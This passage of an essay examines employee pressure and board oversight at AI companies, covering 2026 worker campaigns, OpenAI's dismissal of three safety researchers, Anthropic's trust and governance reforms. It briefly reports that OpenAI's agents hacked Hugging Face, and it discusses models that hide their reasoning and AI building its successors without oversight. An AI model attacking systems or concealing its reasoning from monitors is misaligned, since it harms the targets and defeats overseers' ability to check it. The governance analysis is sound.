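An episode at Google shows how hard it can be to tell whether employee pressure strengthens or weakens oversight. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics, including issues such as facial recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees objected to her public statements on transgender rights and immigration, and more than 2,000 signed a petition asking Google to remove her. On 4 April, little more than a week after the announcement, Google dissolved the whole council.

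The petition was aimed at Google's management, since the council had no power to grant or refuse its demand. The signatories would have said they were restraining their employer by stopping it from lending its name to prejudice. Yet Google ended up with one fewer outside body reviewing its work, though a weak one with no authority to stop anything. The signatories are only partly responsible for that, because they had asked for a change of one member, and Google chose to abolish the council.

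If conservative employees had gathered 2,000 names against a council member because she campaigned for transgender rights, many of the original signatories would have called that bullying. They could reply that the cases differ because James's views were harmful to people whom Google's products affect and the campaigner's are not. That may be true, but it is an argument about who is right about transgender rights, and someone on the other side would make the same argument in reverse. It can't show that staff have the standing to remove advisers.

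The petition's means were milder than the staff letter's because it did not threaten a mass departure. Google's executives could have refused and gone on running the company. The petition is therefore easier to defend as a use of voice, whatever one thinks of its aim, and the executives bear more of the blame for the outcome because they had a real choice.

### Whom the campaigns of 2026 pressed

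AI workers organised more in 2026 than ever before, but their campaigns are only loosely comparable to November 2023 because hardly any involved demands to a board.

| Campaign | Whom it pressed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Executives at Google and OpenAI | Limits on military use |
| Google staff letter, April | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai | Refusal of classified military work |
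| DeepMind union drive, London | DeepMind's management | A right to refuse some projects |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | The US government | Tools for slowing AI development |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September | AI companies | Safeguards, and kept promises |
| Letter from three dismissed researchers, October | OpenAI's directors and safety committees | Models that people can monitor, and outside evaluators |

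The campaigns against military work mostly failed. In 2018 a large staff protest had persuaded Google not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In April 2026 more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai, according to Andrias, but Google still signed a deal with the Pentagon. Lovely reports that it allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful use" in classified settings. OpenAI agreed to similar work.

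*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 employees of AI companies who asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories said they went to the government because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so persuading a single employer would achieve little.

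The campaign also had the support of company leaders, so it was hardly a revolt. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies welcomed the campaign in statements quoted by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The all-affected principle favors a campaign like this, because the signatories were asking a body elected by at least some of the affected people to make a decision that the companies could not make by themselves.

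The pressure on executives grew in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Workers at several companies urged their leaders to pause, according to a New York Times article published in The Irish Times. In the same week, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked those staying in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

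DeepMind staff in London voted in May to unionise, and by December a formal ballot covering 1,200 employees was approaching. They want a collective agreement that would let them refuse to work on, for example, technology that allows armies to automate killing. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), management's legal position is that a union may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over projects. The agreement would let an engineer decline to build a weapon but not decide whether anyone else builds it, which makes this one of the most modest claims in the table.

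A bolder proposal, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, is that safety-minded staff form loose organisations, without seeking official recognition as unions, and rely on the law protecting employees who act together. These groups could then make agreements across companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because they expect Anthropic to build one first. OpenAI's group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic tried. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would need to fear that the other was getting ahead. The blog suggests that unions' deals attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, though it concedes that this example may be on the edge of what is legal.

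The proposal would restrain leaders, which counts in its favor. Its weakness is that it needs so few people. According to the blog, a company will want to negotiate if "a dozen top AI researchers threaten to walk". A dozen researchers who wanted to drop every safety test would have the same leverage, and they could also call their friends at Anthropic. Outsiders could more easily accept an agreement of this kind if its terms were public and it lasted only until a government could decide.

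### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had pressed the company on safety from inside, and they and OpenAI disagree about whether it dismissed them for that.

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it to find out what a model is doing. Balesni and Korbak had worked to preserve this ability. In early September the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal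 phones, and found that some had set their chats with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source. They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of the reasons in writing.

- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
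- **Korbak** says it was the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, and Korbak was the technical contact for that work, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.
- **Wang** says it was for opening an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported the mistake at once, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* recounts.

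OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described. It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once. It told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the letter the three then sent to its directors and safety committees.

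Outsiders can't determine whether the accusations are true, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Astral Codex Ten says they look false and Wiblin suspects a pretext, but both sympathise with the researchers' cause. A company may have sound legal reasons for keeping a personnel file private. The old board may also have had sound reasons for its silence in 2023, but the staff who signed the letter did not accept them.

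The contrast with 2023 matters whichever account is true. Three employees who wanted more oversight lost their jobs in one afternoon, whereas the 745 who wanted less of it in 2023 kept theirs, and their most senior colleagues had signed first. Lovely writes that Google dismissed 50 employees in 2024 after they protested against a contract with the Israeli government, and their numbers did not protect them. Pressure on behalf of a popular leader is the easiest kind to organise, because he is unlikely to punish anyone for it. Pressure against him is much riskier, unless the executives agree with it, as they did with *Pacing the Frontier*. So the pressure that is easier to justify is usually harder to exert, which is a problem for anyone who relies on staff as the last check on a leader.

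The three researchers who warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak have a stake in the matter, but such fear would do harm even if OpenAI had been right about all three.

### If the laboratories need fewer people

Staff have had this influence because companies can't easily replace them. AI companies are trying to build systems that do AI research, and if they succeed, staff's threats to leave will lose much of their force. Lovely tells researchers that once they make themselves obsolete, their leverage "goes away first, then ours". According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin as soon as 2027. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union in place before management could claim machines were able to replace them.

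The companies' own statements lend this some support. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".

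Anthropic measured the 80 percent figure itself, nobody outside has checked it, and a company about to sell shares has reason to advertise what its product can do. The figure also counts only code, which is part of the work. If a researcher spends 40 percent of her week writing code and Claude does 80 percent of that unsupervised, it saves her 32 percent of the week. A company of 770 such people could then do the same work with about 524, but it could not do that work if all 524 left, because someone has to choose what to try, judge whether the results mean anything and notice when the code is wrong.

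The companies' behaviour suggests they know this. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of good researchers at tens of millions of dollars each, and Steinhorn writes that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years. Few employers would pay so much for people they expected to replace within months. But the companies may also pay so much because they think the next year or two will decide the race, after which they will need far fewer people.

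Automation might increase some people's leverage before it reduces everyone's. If machines do most of the work and 20 people direct them, those 20 can stop the company by themselves. Twenty people are easier to organise than 770, but they are also easier to buy off, and they are an even smaller sample of the people the decision affects.

In the earlier illustration, a deserted company scored 10, and the directors did best to refuse whenever the chance of an exodus was below 44 percent. If automation lets a deserted company carry on well enough to score 30, that threshold rises to 57 percent. If it lets the company score 60, as much as yielding does, a board facing the staff letter could refuse however likely an exodus was.

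When a board dismisses a chief executive today, it depends on hundreds of employees to stop taking his orders, which leaves him with little power. In a laboratory that runs largely on AI, he might need the cooperation only of whoever holds the passwords. Employees would then lose the power to overrule the board on his behalf, which would seem to help oversight, but they would also lose the power to enforce his dismissal by refusing to work for him.

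## Rules that would give employees a voice but not a veto

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could accept a decision that nobody had explained to them, or they could threaten to leave. A company can offer a middle option by giving staff the right to hear the reasons for a decision and respond to them, while the directors still make the decision. It has to write these rules before a dispute starts, because afterwards everyone can see which side each rule would help. If AI replaces many researchers, staff will also have less power to demand such rules later.

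### Directors elected by staff

Employees could elect two of a company's seven directors by secret ballot, much as German workers do under codetermination. The two would see the same papers as the other five and have to keep them confidential. They could argue against dismissing the chief executive, but the others could outvote them.

Board seats for elected employees would have changed less at OpenAI than one might expect, because three of the six directors already worked there. The four directors who dismissed Altman left out both him and Brockman, who chaired the board, and they could have left out an elected employee in the same way. The board would therefore also need a rule that every director except the one under discussion gets notice and the evidence. The outside directors badly misjudged how staff would react to a dismissal without reasons. With this rule, two elected employees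 could have warned them that staff would not accept it.

An elected employee might warn the chief executive, who controls her pay and promotion, so she would need protection from dismissal during her term and for some time afterward. She would probably own equity too, and OpenAI's 2019 rule on conflicts would have barred her from voting on who is chief executive. The simplest fix is to let her attend, argue and record a dissent, but not vote on that question.

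### A duty to consult and give reasons

Under this rule, the board has three days after a dismissal to explain its case in confidence to a panel of five elected employees. It listens to their objections and then sends all staff a short written account that answers them. The board does not have to follow the panel's advice. German employers already have to hear the works council, a body that employees elect, before they dismiss anyone other than a senior executive, and a dismissal without that hearing is void.

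The board could withhold legal advice and the names of people who had complained. Protecting those names matters because the managers who had complained about Altman were working for him again within days. At a listed company, an unannounced dismissal is inside information, so the panel's members could not trade shares until the public knew.

This device would probably have helped the most in 2023. The signatories objected that the board had never provided written evidence, but Sutskever's memo existed. Five employees who had read the memo could have told their colleagues that its complaint was serious without revealing its contents. Many people might still have signed because they feared a collapse, but they would have known there was another side.

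A board could satisfy the rule with a reason as vague as "not consistently candid," which OpenAI's board gave for firing Altman. The rule should require enough detail for the accused executive to answer the charge. That would also have given Altman the chance to respond that WilmerHale's lawyers found he never got. Leaks are harder to prevent, and a board that expects them will tell the panel as little as it can.

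### A waiting period and a secret ballot

After a dismissal, an interim leader could run the company for 14 days while the board waited to appoint a permanent successor. Staff would then vote by secret ballot, an outside firm would count the votes, and the board would respond to the result in writing.

At OpenAI, the 14 days would have ended on Friday 1 December, around the time the share offer was due to close. Employees could have voted separately on Altman's return and on whether the directors should stay, and the board would have seen how many people had actually resigned.

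Staff could still leave during those two weeks, though, and rivals would try to recruit them. A dismissed chief executive could campaign constantly while the directors kept quiet about confidential complaints. The vote might also become a veto in practice, since few boards would defy 90 percent of their staff. Directors can reduce that risk by asking employees about things they know, such as whether they would stay under a different leader and whether the board handled the change competently, rather than who should be chief executive.

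Delaware courts are wary of agreements that bind directors' judgment in advance, and a rule that forbade directors to change their minds for two weeks would raise that concern. A safer rule would let them act sooner if they recorded why.

### A prepared succession plan

A board with a succession plan keeps a current list of people who could take over immediately. It has also decided who will speak to the staff, the main investor and the customers, and in what order.

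OpenAI's directors chose Murati as interim CEO, lost her support within two days, and then found Shear over a weekend. With a succession plan, they would have asked her much earlier whether she would run the company without Altman and what she would need to know before agreeing. If she had said no, they would have had a good reason not to act that Friday.

The main difficulty is that chief executives usually help to write succession plans, and the internal candidates usually owe them their jobs. If a board suddenly starts a plan in secret, anyone who finds out can also guess its intentions. Reviewing the plan every January avoids this second problem, though no plan can ensure that the successor will be popular.

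### Share-sale terms and safety-linked pay

Buyers in a tender offer often keep the right to withdraw if something goes badly wrong before the sale closes. A company could insist that a change of chief executive alone does not trigger that right, so that employees still get the agreed price.

The buyer would want a discount for taking the risk. Suppose Thrive had valued OpenAI at $80 billion on these terms instead of $86 billion. The employee whose units were worth $2.97 million would have received about $2.76 million, so the protection would have cost her roughly $210,000. In return, Altman's dismissal would not have threatened her sale.

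The protection would have covered only the units she sold. Investors planned to buy about $1 billion of stock, a little over 1 percent of the company, and the units that she and her colleagues kept would still have lost value if OpenAI collapsed. This protection is not available at a listed company, because the market reprices the shares as soon as the news is out.

Safety-linked pay is meant to change what employees want in the longer run. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests performance share units, which usually deliver a variable number of shares after three years. An employee might receive 1,300 shares if the company meets its safety goals and 500 if it has a serious accident.

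This would have done little in 2023, since 1,300 shares in a collapsed company are worth no more than 500 shares. Goals about oversight, such as giving directors the information they ask for, would have been more relevant. But those goals suit senior executives better, because it would be unfair to dock an engineer's pay for what Altman told his board.

The chapter itself raises two further problems. The first is that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over pay. A board that has drifted from its mission should not have that role, and the chapter's preferred alternative is an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. The second is that a researcher's work may cause harm long after her three years are up.

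Its other proposal is to give staff less equity and more cash. A company could raise the cash by selling bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. According to the chapter, probably few investors would buy either. Anthropic has little need to raise cash this way, because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, by the figures Mowshowitz quotes. It could pay new staff mostly in cash, if they would accept that while rivals offered shares.

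### Agreements not to hire the staff

An investment contract could bar a major investor from making a collective job offer to the company's staff for, say, 60 days after a change of chief executive. It could also bar the investor from hiring the dismissed chief executive.

Without Microsoft's offer, employees would have had to scatter among many employers or wait for Altman to find money and computing power for a new company. Some would still have left, because a contract with Microsoft would not have bound the other companies recruiting them.

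The drawback is that employees would lose a job offer because of a promise they never made. In 2010 the US Justice Department made six companies, including Apple and Google, end agreements not to cold-call one another's employees, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle the workers' claims. A short clause in a genuine investment contract has a better chance in court than a bare promise between competitors, but it would still invite a challenge, particularly in California. The clause should forbid only the blanket offer and leave each employee free to apply. Microsoft might have refused even that, and a company that needs billions of dollars has little leverage to insist.

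### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried a different approach, giving people who own none of the company the power to choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, a public benefit corporation with a special class of shares held by a trust. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

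The trust was slow to use its power. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to a company statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned a month later, and the seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). That left three trust appointees and three other directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

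Anthropic rearranged its shares for its stock market listing on 19 November. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The trust, one share | Electing and removing most directors | None |
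| F | The seven founders jointly, one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters | None |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their joint vote, and if they can't agree, it generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, their share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The company then waits another 450 days before cancelling it. After that, public shareholders would decide the general votes, and the trust would keep its own seats.

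*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies Anthropic's trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they can stop a decision only through the directors they choose. They also can't dismiss Amodei themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) therefore needs qualifying where it gives the trust four of the seven directors and the power to stop company decisions.

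The trust's fourth seat is also weaker than the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright. It also nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. HeadTopics is an aggregator, but Mowshowitz also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier", and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. If the founders opposed the chief executive's dismissal, the trust's three directors would need the vote of someone the founders could have kept off the board.

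It is harder to establish who can change the trust itself. Public shareholders cannot do it alone. Before the listing, loops found that nobody could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, and inferred that any way of overriding the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) lists approval by 85 percent of the voting power as one way to amend the trust, but that figure predates the listing and was checked by an AI model.

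If the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, the employees do so through their Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. Someone who has pledged 50,000 shares has about five times the say of someone who has pledged 10,000, and a new recruit who has pledged nothing has almost none. One merit of this arrangement is that employees' votes are based on money they have promised to give away. But it does not give employees an equal say, and those who hold the most shares can pledge the most.

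A threat of mass resignation would very likely still work at Anthropic. The trustees have no shares to lose, but they and their directors would still have to choose, as OpenAI's board did, between standing by a decision and keeping the company together. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power and could hire its researchers. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are harder to organise than OpenAI's 770 were. If Mowshowitz is right, though, staff who had the founders on their side might not need to threaten anything, because they could use their votes.

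### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them at any time. Investors and employees own most of the shares, but their shares do not give them that power.

The weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, every Foundation director except one also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. If the Foundation had wanted to replace the company's directors for protecting him, nearly all its directors would have had to remove themselves from the company's board.

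Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions before she agreed not to oppose the restructuring:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers.
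- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board.
- Her office gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached his own agreement with OpenAI, which included safety terms and a commitment to stay in the state.

These conditions help most with decisions about particular models. A committee with the power to halt a release can do so without dismissing anyone, so staff would have less reason to revolt. The conditions help much less with a dispute about the chief executive, because two independent directors can object and tell the attorney general what is happening but can't outvote the rest of the board.

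The notice requirement might have slowed events in November 2023, when control of the board changed in four days. An official who learned of a plan to replace most of the directors could have asked whether they were agreeing to it to serve the mission. If she disliked the answer, she could have sued, though the staff might have left before a judge heard the case.

The threat would work here too, and the Foundation now has a financial reason to give in. At the $852 billion valuation that investors set in March 2026, the 26 percent stake it received in the restructuring would be worth about $220 billion, before any dilution. The Foundation plans to pay for its charitable work from that stake, which would lose much of its value if the staff left. In 2023, the nonprofit had only a distant claim on profits above very high limits.

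### What the published safety frameworks promise

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. A framework could commit a company in advance to the kind of oversight that a dispute strains. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

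Their "risk governance" category had six parts, including board-level oversight, auditing and decision-making. The median score for the category was 20 percent, and they concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent". Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. It was often unclear who had the final say, or a veto, over a step such as pausing development.

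Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, so a low score does not prove that a board is idle. But in a dispute, outsiders and new employees have little except the written commitments to go by. A company that adopted the best existing answer to each governance question would have scored 75 percent, so the low scores are not due to a lack of known methods.

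These documents are also starting to have legal force. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### If the staff can always leave

One objection is that a determined workforce could override any of these rules. OpenAI already had written rules in 2023. Every employee had agreed that the Charter came before their financial stakes, and the bylaws plainly let the board dismiss Altman, yet he was back within five days. Companies also rewrite their rules, and Stelling and colleagues found that some safety commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. On this view, a ballot or panel would be a formality, and the staff would still get what they want.

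The objection is right that no rule can or should force people to keep working for a board they distrust. But the directors gave way because they thought a mass departure was likely, not because staff had a legal right to leave, which they had always had. Rules can change how likely a mass departure is.

In the earlier illustration, directors who put the chance of an exodus at 70 percent were better off yielding, because refusing was worth 37 and yielding was worth 60. Suppose guaranteed share sales and a ban on collective job offers cut that chance to 35 percent. Refusing is then worth 68.5, which is more than 60, so the directors can keep to their decision.

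Rules also change how much a board can learn from a threat to leave. In the earlier example, the overnight letter lowered the directors' confidence in their case against Altman only from 80 percent to about 73 percent. Now suppose that a panel has read the evidence, two weeks have passed, and nearly all employees still vote in secret for his return. If that result was 80 percent likely when the board was wrong and only 20 percent likely when it was right, the directors' confidence should fall from 80 percent to 50 percent.

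So rules that help a board resist a hasty threat should also make it take a considered one more seriously. Directors who want the protection of a waiting period have to accept that they may learn by the end of it that they were wrong.
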